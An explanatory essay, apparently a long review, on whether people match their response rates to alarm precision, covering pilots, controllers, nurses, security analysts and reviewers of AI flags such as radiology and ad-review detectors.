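Suppose 100 people are searching for treasure that lies down one of two roads, a satnav picks the right road 75% of the time, and everyone who takes the right road shares the treasure equally. If all 100 follow the satnav, each can expect 0.75/100, or 0.0075, of the treasure, while one person who took the other road would have a 25% chance of getting all of it. More people should therefore switch until 75 follow the satnav and 25 do not, when everyone can expect 0.01 of the treasure on either road.

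Alpern and Broom prove that as the number of searchers grows, the probability of following the pointer approaches the pointer's reliability. This holds in the only symmetric equilibrium, where everyone uses the same strategy and nobody gains by changing theirs alone. With fewer searchers, people should follow the pointer with a probability slightly above its reliability. With five searchers and four roads, that probability is 0.53 when the reliability is 0.5, and 0.78 when it is 0.75.

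Even a lone searcher may do best to ignore the pointer sometimes, because in this model a wrong pointer stays wrong. Someone who always followed it would keep returning to the junction and taking the same wrong road. The closest parallel with alarms is a real fault that keeps setting off the same alarm. An operator who always ignored that alarm would never find the fault.

Evolution can also favour mixing because one bad year may wipe out a population whose members all make the same choice. *To maximize or randomize?* tested a model of this kind with financial choices and found that people randomised more often when the payoffs made randomising the better choice in evolutionary terms.

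An operator alone at a console has no rivals to share a prize with, so the satnav result does not apply. Nurses who hear the same alarm are a little closer to that situation, since one response is enough, but they would do better to agree on who goes. The other three conditions are realistic for a lone operator. Sensors wear out and technicians repair them, busy people lose more with each interruption, and many faults last until somebody deals with them.

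The simulated plant met none of these conditions to any great extent. The precision was fixed, each response took the same few clicks, and every container left the station after five seconds. The students who mixed their responses may have been following a habit that is useful elsewhere but did not help them in the experiment.

### Why do mixers answer too many alarms?

At every precision where anyone mixed responses, the students who mixed answered alarms 10 to 17 percentage points more often than matching predicts. Only some of the explanations predict this excess, so it can help distinguish between them.

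| Explanation | Needs feedback after each decision? | Predicted response rate | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for patterns | Yes | About equal to precision | Guessing games |
| Copying the expected number of true alarms | No | About equal to precision | Guessing games |
| Using a few recent outcomes | Yes | Depends on the rule | Guessing games |
| Sampling from a belief about each alarm | No | About equal to precision | Visual tasks |
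| Misjudging precision | No | Above low precisions, below high ones | One alarm experiment |
| Reluctance to ignore every alarm | No | Above precision when ignoring all is best | Only indirectly, with alarms that people could check |

People in guessing games deviate from exact matching by over-matching, which means choosing the better-paying option more often than matching predicts. When both errors carry equal penalties and alarm precision is 0.1 or 0.3, ignoring the alarm pays better, so an over-matcher would answer fewer than 10% or 30% of alarms, respectively. The students who mixed answering and ignoring answered more than that, so over-matching doesn't explain their responses at these precisions.

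Misjudging the alarm's precision could explain how students responded when it was 0.1, since on average they overestimated it. It doesn't explain the responses at 0.7, where students underestimated the precision but those who mixed their responses still answered 84% of alarms, probably because most of them were trying to answer every alarm.

That leaves reluctance as the best candidate at low precisions, perhaps combined with expectation matching. A student might expect three alarms in ten to be true and then answer one or two more to be safe. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from nine students, and the 90% cut-off may account for some of the excess at a precision of 0.1.

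A fairly simple experiment could settle the matter by having one group respond to alarms and another bet on whether a coloured light was "type A" or "type B", with the same odds and payoffs and no feedback. If both groups mixed their responses but only the alarm group responded too often, the mixing would come from a general habit of matching and the extra responses from a reluctance to ignore alarms.

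## Does the pattern hold outside the student laboratory?

Only part of the pattern holds outside the student laboratory. Pilots and drivers often respond less, or less well, when more of the alarms are false. But no study in a working setting or a realistic simulator has shown people matching their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. The two most direct studies of trained professionals, one of commercial pilots and one of air traffic controllers, found no drop in responses as false alarms became more common.

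Few of these studies collected the data needed to distinguish probability matching from a general decline in responding. Making that distinction requires separate counts of the true and false alarms people answered, at two or more levels of precision.

### Pilots and drivers

Bliss (1997), in *Alarm Reaction Patterns by Pilots as a Function of Reaction Modality*, gave 24 pilots tracking and monitoring tasks, along with alarms that were true 75% of the time. The pilots answered the alarms by pressing keys in one session and by speaking in the other. They were quicker with the keys but answered more alarms by voice.

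An experiment with one level of precision can't show whether response rates vary with precision. It does count a little against exact matching, which predicts a response rate of 75% whatever method people use to respond. The pilots' rate changed with the method, so it can't have been exactly 75% both times. Perhaps it changed because speaking left their hands free for tracking, so that each response interfered less with their other work.

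In *Alarm Relevance and Reliability*, Newlin, Bustamante and Bliss (2008) later varied the alarms' precision. They had 20 commercial pilots fly a simulated round trip between Washington Dulles and Boston, with 20 cabin-pressure alarms along the way. Some came from a system that was right 60% of the time and some from one that was right 80% of the time. The pilots followed the established procedures with both systems.

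This result contradicts matching, which predicts that the pilots would have answered about 20 percentage points more of the alarms from the better system. If each pilot had ten alarms from each system, chance would typically have shifted that average difference by only four or five points, so the experiment would very likely have detected the effect. The pilots had also noticed the difference between the systems, since Newlin (2008), a thesis on the same experiment, reports that they trusted the more reliable one more.

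Newlin and colleagues attribute the result to training, which they think leads pilots to "overmatch", or answer more alarms than the alarms' precision would suggest. Training may be the cause, but answering every alarm was probably also the best policy, because both systems were right more than half the time and missing a loss of cabin pressure is much worse than running an unneeded checklist. The pilots responded faster and more often above 25,000 feet, where they rated the alarms as more relevant. A loss of pressure is more dangerous at that height, so the pilots seem to have responded to the consequences of a miss, which play no part in probability matching.

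Student pilots responded less steadily in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, where they did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert warned them of nearby aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with them less and their tracking improved, which suggests that they gained something by responding less. The drop in compliance is a cry-wolf effect, but it could come from matching, from more students ignoring the alerts altogether, or from students checking the traffic display for themselves.

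The largest dataset on pilots comes from real flights. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, describes an analysis by Yasuo Ishihara of Honeywell, which makes a system that warns crews when they are flying too close to the ground. Ishihara used the system's records from more than 18 million flights and measured how long after an alert the aircraft's nose rose by more than 1.4 degrees. The most common response time was two seconds. Crews responded to most kinds of alert at similar rates, although Ishihara had expected them to respond much more often to "pull up" than to milder warnings.

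Of the alerts for unsafe clearance above the ground, 57% were false, mostly because of bad altimeter readings or faulty switches on the landing gear or flaps. Yet one alert in this class, the warning for flying low with the landing gear up, had the second-highest response rate of all. This could be evidence against matching, but there are other possible explanations. The 57% covers the whole class, and the gear warning may have been more precise than the rest. Crews can also check the landing gear at a glance. The records also omit the time of day and the weather, which matter because the standard procedures did not require crews to respond in clear daylight.

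In *Alarm mistrust in automobiles*, Bliss and Acton (2003) tested 70 people in a driving simulator with collision alarms that were true 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. The alarms came from the console in the first experiment and indicated a direction in the second, which used the same people. In both experiments, people reacted to the alarms and swerved significantly better when the alarms were more reliable, but they still had some collisions when the alarms were always right.

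Three levels of alarm precision make this a better test of matching than the 1997 experiment. But reactions can improve because people respond more often, sooner or more skilfully, and only how often they respond bears on matching. The top level, where every alarm is true, also can't distinguish matching from the all-or-none policy, because people using either would answer every alarm.

### People sorting long lists of alarms

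Operators in process plants rarely face one alarm at a time. In a nuclear power station, a major incident can set off 50 to 300 alarms a minute, according to figures cited in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues. They wanted to know whether operators miss important alarms because so many of the others are unimportant or because the alarms come so fast.

The experiment had 45 participants in nine groups of five. Each person watched a scrolling list of alarm messages and clicked a button to classify each message as one of four targets or as a non-target. In their spare moments, they judged whether pairs of rotated figures were the same. Targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages, and a new message arrived every one, four or eight seconds.

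The share of targets did not significantly affect how well people detected them, but the pace did. People did worse when a message arrived every second than when one arrived every four or eight seconds. Stanton and colleagues chose people who did not work in control rooms, because anyone could learn the task in a few minutes.

This null result is sometimes relevant to alarm design, but it provides very little evidence about matching. People had to classify every message, and they could read it first. The researchers also scored them on how well they separated targets from non-targets, not on how willing they were to call something a target. Under Stanton and colleagues' formula, someone who catches 80% of targets and wrongly picks 20% of the other messages scores 0.875, while a more cautious person who catches 60% and wrongly picks 5% scores 0.874. If 2% of messages are targets, the first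 person responds to about 21% of all messages and the second to about 6%. Response rates could therefore have changed a great deal with the share of targets without affecting the score. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

An experiment called Cry Wolf comes closer to a test. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) asked 51 people to judge 50 simulated alerts about "impossible travel", where someone logs in to the same account from two cities too far apart to travel between in that time. For each alert, participants saw details such as the type of internet provider and the number of failed logins, and decided whether to escalate it to a senior analyst. Half the alerts were false for one group and nearly all were false for the other, but participants didn't know the proportion in advance.

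The sources disagree on the exact false alarm rate. Roden's thesis gives 96%, with two true alerts out of 50. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) and *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) give 86%, which the 2020 paper describes as seven true alerts out of 50. The thesis and the 2020 paper both describe a pool of 73 alerts, but 25 are classed as true in the thesis and 30 in the paper. The most likely explanation is that the researchers reclassified five alerts as true after the thesis. The results below use the original classification.

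| | Half of alerts false | 96% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 26 |
| True alerts escalated | 84% | 98% |
| False alerts escalated | 32% | 26% |
| All alerts escalated | 58% | 29% |
| Average time taken | 14 minutes | 19 minutes |

(The share of all alerts escalated follows from the two rows above it and the number of true and false alerts.)

The overall response rate was half as high in the second group, but most of that fall came from there being fewer true alerts to find, rather than from people responding to precision. If the second group had escalated 84% of true alerts and 32% of false ones, as the first group did, its overall rate would have been about 34%. Only the remaining five points, from 34% to 29%, have to be explained by a change in how people treated the alerts. With the later classification, that remainder would be nearer ten points.

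Blind matching clearly does not fit these results. Both groups escalated true alerts far more often than false ones, and the second group escalated 29% of its alerts when 4% were true (14% by the later count). One participant in that group described escalating more alerts than seemed necessary so that no threat would be missed. This sounds much like the reluctance to ignore all alarms, which could explain why students in the simulated plant answered too many.

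Escalating that many alerts could also have been sensible. Of the two true alerts, people in the second group caught just under two on average, while making about 12.5 unneeded escalations. They did better than someone who escalated nothing if missing an attack is more than about 6.4 times as bad as an unneeded escalation, which would be true under Chowdhury and Tanvir's ratio of ten to one.

The second group did not miss more real attacks, so there was no cry-wolf effect in the share of true alerts escalated. But this is weak evidence, because the 98% comes from only two alerts, one of which Roden had designed to be obvious. The comparison of times is also uncertain, because the second group included most of the volunteers recruited outside class, who tended to take longer. The experiment also provides little evidence about professionals. Of the 52 people originally recruited, 41 came from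 two university courses, and only two had experience in cyber security, both in the first group.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers see a conflict alert when the system projects that two aircraft will soon come closer together than the rules allow, and a low-altitude warning when an aircraft is too near the ground or an obstacle. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, compared records of 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings at US facilities with recordings of what the controllers said. The researchers counted a response if a controller spoke to a pilot or another controller about the situation, before or after the alert.

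| Type of alert | Alerts | Received a response | Nuisance, first estimate | Nuisance, highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, en route | 231 | 38% | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict, near airports | 376 | 56% | 44% | 81% |
| Low altitude, en route | 46 | 9% | 91% | 97% |
| Low altitude, near airports | 132 | 39% | 61% | 87% |

This table could be read as evidence of probability matching. If 62% of en route conflict alerts were nuisances, then 38% were useful, and controllers responded to exactly 38% of the alerts. The percentages also match exactly in the other three rows.

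The match is perfect because the researchers counted an alert as a nuisance whenever the controller did nothing and no safety incident followed. No incident followed any of the alerts, so every unanswered alert counted as a nuisance, and the share of useful alerts had to equal the response rate, whether controllers answered 5% of alerts or 95%. The higher estimates also count alerts where the controller had dealt with the problem before the alert went off, which was the case for about two thirds of the aircraft that received a response. Neither estimate is an independent measure of precision, so neither can be used to test for matching.

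The study is much more useful for showing why an ignored alert need not be a mistake. About half of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts were military flights, training flights or others with a special status, and many of their paths had been arranged with the controllers beforehand. These alerts were correct by the system's rules but required no action from the controllers. Nearly a third of the en route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for a response to have taken effect.

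Controllers were often slow even when an alert came before any response. They took a median of 78 seconds to tell a pilot about the other aircraft and 88 seconds to give an instruction, apparently because they were waiting to see how the situation developed. In a later paper, *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (2008), the same researchers argue that standard signal detection theory is incomplete for this kind of work, because controllers may act independently of an alert or wait until they know more.

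Allendoerfer and colleagues worry that so many nuisance alerts will make controllers less responsive to real danger, but concede that their data do not show whether this happens. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for that effect in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They used radar tracks to classify 497 conflict alerts from five facilities as true or false, and to see whether and when the aircraft changed course. Of these alerts, 47% were false.

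At facilities with a higher share of false alerts, controllers did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond to them more slowly, and aircraft did not come too close together more often. Wickens and colleagues concluded that there was no sign of a cry-wolf effect. As in the earlier study, controllers often acted before the alert.

This is the best field evidence on matching, because it separates true alerts from false ones and compares several levels of precision. Controllers who matched blindly would answer 70% of true alerts at a facility where 70% of alerts were true, and only 40% where 40% were true. Response rates did not follow this pattern. However, the comparison covers only five facilities, which differ in their traffic and staff, so it could have missed a moderate effect. A radar track also shows a response only if the aircraft changes course. Allendoerfer and colleagues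 found that, of the aircraft that received a response to a conflict, about nine in ten got a spoken advisory and only about a third got an instruction to change their flight, so radar would have missed many of the advisories.

Controllers may hardly use the alerts, so the result does not show that they use them well. A controller who watches the radar and spots most conflicts before an alert appears will respond equally well whether or not the alerts are accurate. Matching is a theory about people who rely on the alarm, so it may not apply to these controllers.

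Precision can be far lower than it was in the American facilities. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which experts judged 313 to be false. A controller who matched would respond to about two of these, and so would be hard to distinguish from one who ignored them all. Yet responding to all 315 would be the better policy if missing a real conflict were more than about 157 times as bad as an unneeded response. That condition is easy to meet when a response is a quick look at two aircraft and a miss could lead to a collision.

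### Nurses on hospital wards

Hospitals have a similar problem with alarms that are accurate but need no action. In a newborn unit in Kenya, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who waits half a minute before getting up will usually find that the alarm has stopped. Waiting is an easy way to check, but it delays help for the babies who need it. A researcher who counted only the nurse's trips to the bedside would find a low response rate but could not tell whether the nurse was probability matching, losing trust in the alarms or sensibly waiting.

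In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observers judged 42% of intensive-care nurses' responses to alarms to be effective. The rate was 39% before the nurses received a manual on managing alarms and 47% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the signs and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Ineffective responses included ignoring the alarm, answering late, and silencing it or switching it off without looking into the cause. The effective rate therefore cannot show how many alarms went unanswered, and it would not establish matching even if about 42% of the alarms were true. A nurse who answered every alarm, but half of them late, would have an effective rate of no more than 50%.

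Questionnaires are even harder to interpret. Kamuyalo, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 434 critical-care nurses in five hospitals in Malawi for *Nurses’ Clinical Alarm–Related Behaviors and Their Associated Factors*. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the nurses averaged 4.3 for responding to all alarms in their area and 4.5 for responding immediately. But they averaged near the middle of the scale for not responding to alarms they believed were false.

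These answers are not very consistent with each other, and neither can be converted into a response rate. Kamuyalo and colleagues acknowledge that nurses may have exaggerated their good habits. They also cite reports that 70% to 90% of hospital alarms are false or need no action. Nurses who matched their response rate to the share of alarms that need action would leave most alarms unanswered, which is hard to reconcile with saying that they respond to nearly all of them.

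The nurses' answers about how often they ignore alarms that seem false varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.44 when the highest possible is about 2. Many must therefore have answered well away from the middle, some towards "never" and others towards "always". That fits a mixture of people with different policies better than a group in which everyone ignores about half of the alarms they doubt. But the answers are the nurses' opinions of what they usually do, and no one checked them against the alarms.

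Researchers who film nurses don't have to rely on the nurses' own accounts. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) combined video with a questionnaire in a neonatal intensive-care unit with private rooms. Video can show who came and how quickly, but researchers still have to judge whether each alarm deserved a response and what the nurse already knew about the baby.

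### Why records from real work seldom test matching

Workplace studies usually lack a figure for precision, the share of alarms that are true. The researcher decides which alarms are true in an experiment, but in a workplace someone has to work it out afterwards, and a good response can make a true alarm look false. For example, if a controller responds to an alert by turning an aircraft in time, the two planes stay apart, as they would have if the alert had been false. Allendoerfer and colleagues say that they could not tell which conflicts would have become incidents without the controller's instruction, because that would have required an extensive review of flight paths and plans.

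A "true" alarm can also mean either one that is accurate or one that needs action. Stanton and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten in which operators acted on only 7% of process-control alarms. Another study from that year suggested that operators mostly used the alarm system to keep track of the plant, and that most alarms did not signal a developing danger, so the low figure may not be an extreme cry-wolf effect. If 90% of the alarms were accurate and 7% needed action, an operator who acted on 7% would be responding far too rarely if "true" means accurate, but at the right rate if it means needing action.

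Even with an agreed definition, good judgement can look like matching because workers usually have evidence besides the alarm, such as a radar screen, a patient's colour or a memory of the same sensor failing yesterday. Rules can also hide matching. If an airline tells its pilots to follow a checklist after every alarm, their response rate shows how well they obey the rule rather than what they would choose to do without it.

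Tornado warnings go to the public rather than to trained operators. A household may get only a few in a year, so researchers mostly have to compare the share of households that take shelter, which cannot show whether individual households are probability matching. It is also unclear whether precision should be judged from the forecaster's position or the household's, because a tornado anywhere in the warned area makes the warning correct for the forecaster, but most of the people who sheltered will have seen nothing.

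Many plants log when each alarm goes off and what the operator does next, but Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, note that companies rarely analyse these records. Researchers could run a better field test by using the logs to study a faulty sensor that technicians later repaired, if inspections showed which of its alarms had been true. Suppose the repair raised the alarm's precision from 0.2 to 0.6. Once they had noticed the change, operators who matched blindly would go from answering 20% of both true and false alarms to answering 60% of both. Those who followed the all-or-none policy might go from answering none to answering all. Those who judged each alarm by other evidence would answer a larger share of true alarms than of false ones both before and after the repair.

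## What does matching predict for AI flags that are often wrong, and do people behave that way?

If people match, they will miss most of the real problems an AI flags whenever most of its flags are false. For example, if a model flags 90% of problems but only 8% of its flags are true, people who match would act on 8% of the flags and so deal with fewer than 8% of the problems. Studies of AI flags do not show people behaving this way, but few could have shown it, because most measure how often people agree with a flag without establishing whether the flag was right.

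### Recall times precision

A reviewer who relies on flags catches a real problem only if the AI flags it and the reviewer then acts on the flag. The AI flags a share of the real problems equal to its recall. A reviewer who matches, and cannot tell true flags from false ones, acts on a share of the flags equal to their precision. Therefore

share of real problems caught = recall × precision

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases have a real problem. At a lenient setting, the model has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, so it flags 90 of the real problems and 990 of the 9,900 harmless cases. At a strict setting, its recall is 0.6 and its false-alarm rate is 0.005, so it flags 60 of the real problems and about 50 of the harmless cases.

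| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8% | 55% |
| Problems caught by acting on every flag | 90 | 60 |
| Problems caught by matching | 7.5 | 33 |
| Unneeded responses when matching | 82.5 | 27 |
| Problems caught with time to check 500 flags | 42 | 60 |

A team that acts on every flag catches 90 problems at the lenient setting and 60 at the strict one. At the lenient setting it also makes about 940 more unneeded responses, or about 31 for each extra problem it catches, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is. A team of matchers does better at the strict setting however bad a miss is, because it catches more problems and makes fewer unneeded responses.

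If a miss is less than 11 times as bad as an unneeded response, the lenient setting's precision is below the response threshold, so an all-or-none reviewer ignores all of that setting's flags and catches nothing. If a miss is more than 11 times as bad, the reviewer acts on every flag at both settings.

At the lenient setting, people who check every flag and always get the right answer also catch 90 problems, but they need 12 checks to find each one. At the strict setting, they catch 60 and need fewer than two checks for each. They catch more problems at the lenient setting only if they have time for more than 720 checks.

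A researcher could separate these accounts by reducing false flags while keeping recall the same. Halving the false-alarm rate at the lenient setting would raise precision to 15%. Matchers would then catch about 14 problems instead of 7.5, while people with time to check every flag would catch 90 either way. If recall were raised to 1 instead, matchers would catch only about nine.

People who answer some alarms and ignore others may do somewhat better than matching predicts. In the first chemical-plant experiment, these participants answered about 20% of alarms when 10% were true. Reviewers who answered 20% of the lenient setting's flags would still catch only 18 of the 100 problems.

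### Why good models can give mostly false flags

As with other alarms, even a very accurate model has low precision when problems are rare. If one case in 10,000 has a problem and recall is 0.9, most flags will be false unless the false-alarm rate is below 0.009%. A model can improve a great deal and still have a false-alarm rate above that.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for radiologists, describes an AI that looked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on the routine scans of more than 3,000 cancer patients. It found 97.3% of the clots and correctly cleared 97.7% of the scans without one. But only 1.3% of the patients had a clot, so 68 of its 104 alerts were false, a precision of 35%. Radiologists who matched, acting on 35% of the alerts, would have caught about 12 of the 37 clots, even though the AI flagged 36 of them.

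If 10% of the patients had had a clot, the same model's precision would have been about 83%. Precision can therefore change greatly when a hospital moves a model from patients with suspected clots to patients having routine scans.

Some detectors have low precision partly because they are weak. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* evaluates three tools for spotting AI-generated images of western blots, a common laboratory test for proteins. If one image in 200 were fake, between 0.6% and 1.0% of the images each tool flagged would be fake. A flag from the best tool only roughly doubles the odds that an image is fake.

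Developers may also choose low precision. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, describe AI "judges" that look for faults in AI-generated video adverts before a human reviewer decides. One judge compares the product in each scene with its catalogue photos. Agarwaal and colleagues set it to catch nearly all defects, because a missed defect can reach customers, whereas a reviewer can reject a false flag with one click.

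The test of this judge used 120 scenes, 29 of them defective, that people had labelled without seeing the judge's output. Its results at different settings show the effect matching would have with a real detector.

| Setting | Flags | Precision | Defective scenes flagged | Defective scenes caught by matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 56 | 46% | 26 | 12 |
| Stricter | 21 | 71% | 15 | 11 |
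| Strictest | 8 | 88% | 7 | 6 |

The lenient setting does slightly better here even for matchers, because about a quarter of the scenes were defective. If only 1% of scenes were defective and the judge's recall and false-alarm rates stayed the same, matchers would catch about 2% of the defects at the setting in use and about 4% at either of the others. (These are rough figures, since the strictest setting produced only one false flag.)

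By the same arithmetic, an unchanged judge's flags become less precise as the AI it checks improves. If the video generator improved until 1% of its scenes were defective, the judge's precision at its current setting would fall from 46% to about 3%.

### Do reviewers accept flags at the rate they are true?

Agarwaal and colleagues provide one of the few comparisons between how often people accept AI flags and how often similar flags are true. Five reviewers watched 120 adverts with the judges' findings on screen and voted each finding up or down.

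| Judge | Precision on separately labelled items | Findings accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 46% (26 of 56) | 75% |
| Pronunciation | 31% (28 of 90) | 18% (34 of 187) |
| Caption placement | 12% (15 of 130) | Not shown to reviewers |
| Caption relevance | 8% (4 of 51) | Not shown to reviewers |
| Scene quality | No separate labels | 96% |
| Script | No separate labels | 94% |

At first sight, reviewers' responses to the two judges with both figures don't fit matching. Reviewers accepted far more product findings than matching predicts, and far fewer pronunciation findings.

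But the two columns come from different samples, so the comparison is much weaker than it looks. The labelled pronunciation lines came from an earlier version of the narration software, and Agarwaal and colleagues give no acceptance figure for pronunciation when they compare the judges. They also warn that the reviewed adverts probably had more product defects than the labelled scenes, because the product judge flagged 70% of the reviewed scenes and 47% of the labelled ones.

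This difference could reverse the result for product findings. The judge flagged 70% of the reviewed scenes. If its recall and false-alarm rate were the same in both samples, about 65% of those scenes were defective and its precision on them was about 84%. In that case, the reviewers accepted slightly fewer findings than matching predicts.

Other evidence from the same adverts suggests a much lower precision. Two reviewers checked 60 of the adverts without seeing the judges' findings and marked the product wrong in 26% of scenes on average. The judge had flagged 68% of those scenes. If the reviewers found the right number of defects, no more than 38% of the flags could have been true, and the 75% acceptance rate was about twice what matching predicts. Choosing between the precision estimates of 38% and 84% would require labels for these scenes.

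Reviewers accepted 90% of product findings about garbled text but 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings, and all five accepted garbled-text findings more often. A reviewer who accepted findings at a rate equal to the judge's overall precision, without checking them, would accept both kinds equally often. Reviewers could see the scene and the catalogue photos, so they were probably checking the findings, although matching the judge's precision separately for each kind could also produce a gap.

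The findings changed what people marked. One reviewer saw the same 60 adverts with and without the findings, two weeks apart, and marked the product wrong in 57% of scenes with them and 19% without. Some of the extra marks may be defects the reviewer would have missed, and others may be false findings the reviewer accepted too easily. Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how many were of each kind.

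That reviewer also showed no obvious cry-wolf effect. With findings on screen, the reviewer marked 61% of scenes in the first 20 adverts, 50% in the next 20 and 59% in the last 20. With the findings hidden, the rate fell from 25% to 12%. These figures come from one person, and a reviewer who does not notice that findings are false has no reason to trust them less.

### Radiologists and flags for blood clots

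*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) has the largest set of responses to real AI flags. It covers 389 radiologists and more than 117,000 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, from before and after a hospital system introduced an AI detector. The AI flagged 10.7% of the scans it processed, moved them to the top of the queue and displayed a bright orange alert.

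Radiologists also diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans that the AI flagged. When the AI found no clot, they agreed 97% of the time.

The figure of 84% is consistent with matching, but also with radiologists ignoring the alert, reading every scan and always being right. If this AI were as accurate as the one in the study of cancer patients, its precision would be about 83% in a population where 10% of scans show a clot, which is roughly the rate in this hospital system. Radiologists would then agree with about 83% of flags in either case. For most of these scans, only the radiologist's diagnosis determines whether the flag counts as correct, much as the air traffic controllers' inaction determined which alerts counted as nuisances.

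Changes over time are more informative. Radiologists rejected about 30% of positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. If they had accepted flags at a rate equal to the AI's precision throughout, that precision would have had to rise from about 70% to 88%. That seems unlikely, because the share of scans with a diagnosed clot showed no clear trend and the AI kept the same core functions. Radiologists might instead have matched their own estimate of the precision, which started too low and was later corrected, but to correct it they would have needed to find out which flags were true.

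A cry-wolf effect would have produced the opposite trend. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were good. The radiologists may instead have developed automation bias, a tendency to rely too readily on a machine's answer, or responded to hospital pressure to avoid missed diagnoses. The agreement rates are consistent with all three explanations.

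By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected no positive flags, while the radiologist at the 95th percentile rejected about half. This looks more like radiologists following different policies than all of them rejecting the same share.

Chance could account for some of the spread, though. The median radiologist read 5.4 scans a month while the AI was in use, which would produce only about seven positive flags a year. A radiologist who rejected each flag with probability 0.12 would have about a 41% chance of rejecting none of the seven. A fair comparison would include only radiologists with many flags, or estimate how much of the spread is noise.

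Radiologists who paid a moderate amount of attention to the alerts agreed with positive flags most often. Those who moved the cursor over about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of positive flags, as did those who did so for about 45%, while those in between agreed with 91%. Radiologists who largely ignored the alerts could still agree with most of them because they were reading the same scans. Most had already opened the scan by the time the alert arrived.

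### What an agreement rate leaves out

As with alarms, researchers cannot tell good judgement from blind matching by the overall agreement rate alone. They need to know how often people accept true flags and how often people accept false ones.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect AI advice. Where people gave an answer before seeing the AI's, the rates include only cases in which the two answers differed. This excludes cases where people agreed with the AI because they had already reached the same answer.

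*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, reports that consultants and the AI agreed on 84.1% of readings. In 236 of their 319 disagreements, the AI called the mammogram positive and the consultant called it negative. The AI was right in 157 of these, or about two thirds. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether consultants were filtering out the AI's mistakes, and in most of these 236 cases they had missed a cancer.

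Radiologists can also be good at catching an AI's mistakes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers reviewed a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of the second reader deciding correctly were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. Second readers also dismissed a few of the AI's correct positive findings. They were more sceptical of the AI but could still pick out many of its errors, which blind matchers could not do. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI produced more false positives.

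In other circumstances, people follow false flags too readily. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, researchers showed radiologists chest X-rays without signs of disease and set the AI's answer to "abnormal" for eight of them. Radiologists wrongly called these images abnormal 51% of the time without AI and 80% to 86% of the time with it. Without a box marking the suspicious area, the rate was 86.0% when the AI's result would be kept on file and 80.5% when it would be deleted. This suggests that people may accept a doubtful flag partly because someone could later ask why they ignored it.

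Some researchers use how often people dismiss alerts to estimate how often the alerts are false. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) compares the precision of a new alert system with published override rates, the shares of alerts that clinicians dismiss. It assumes that override rates of 49% to 96% in drug-safety systems are close to the shares of alerts that are false. This would be true if clinicians dismissed every false alert and no true ones, or if they matched, dismissing the same share of alerts as are false. But clinicians who dismiss nearly every alert could have an override rate of 96% even if half the alerts were true. The paper acknowledges that clinicians may override useful alerts.

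### Do people respond to how reliable the AI is?

None of the studies of AI flags described above both varied the flags' precision and recorded responses to true and false flags separately. Experiments on other kinds of AI advice come closer to doing both.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to judge whether statements were true or false. The AI gave each statement an accurate probability of being true, so about 90% of statements rated at 0.9 were true. The study shows how people respond as the AI becomes more reliable, although it didn't give everyone a plain flag with one overall precision.

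At a stated probability of 0.9, always following the AI gives 90% accuracy, while matching gives 82%, by the same arithmetic as in the guessing game. At 0.5, both give 50%.

When the AI was confident, people were significantly less accurate than they would have been by following it, which fits matching. But when the AI was uncertain, people were more accurate than the AI alone. Matching cannot explain this because it assumes people have no information of their own.

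Agarwal and colleagues found that the shortfall was better explained by people giving too much weight to their own judgement. They responded about as strongly to the AI's probabilities as they should have. They would therefore override a confident AI too often, but not at random the way matchers would.

Doctors in another experiment gave too little weight to the AI itself. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care doctors descriptions of hypothetical patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection before and after seeing a test result. Huang and colleagues randomly presented the result as coming from a dipstick test or an AI, with the same accuracy either way. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less when the result was presented as coming from the AI.

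The doctors varied widely around that average. About a third largely ignored the AI. If they had not changed their estimates at all, and everyone else had responded as strongly to the AI as to a dipstick, the average change would have been 33% smaller than for a dipstick. The doctors who ignored the AI could therefore account for most of the gap.

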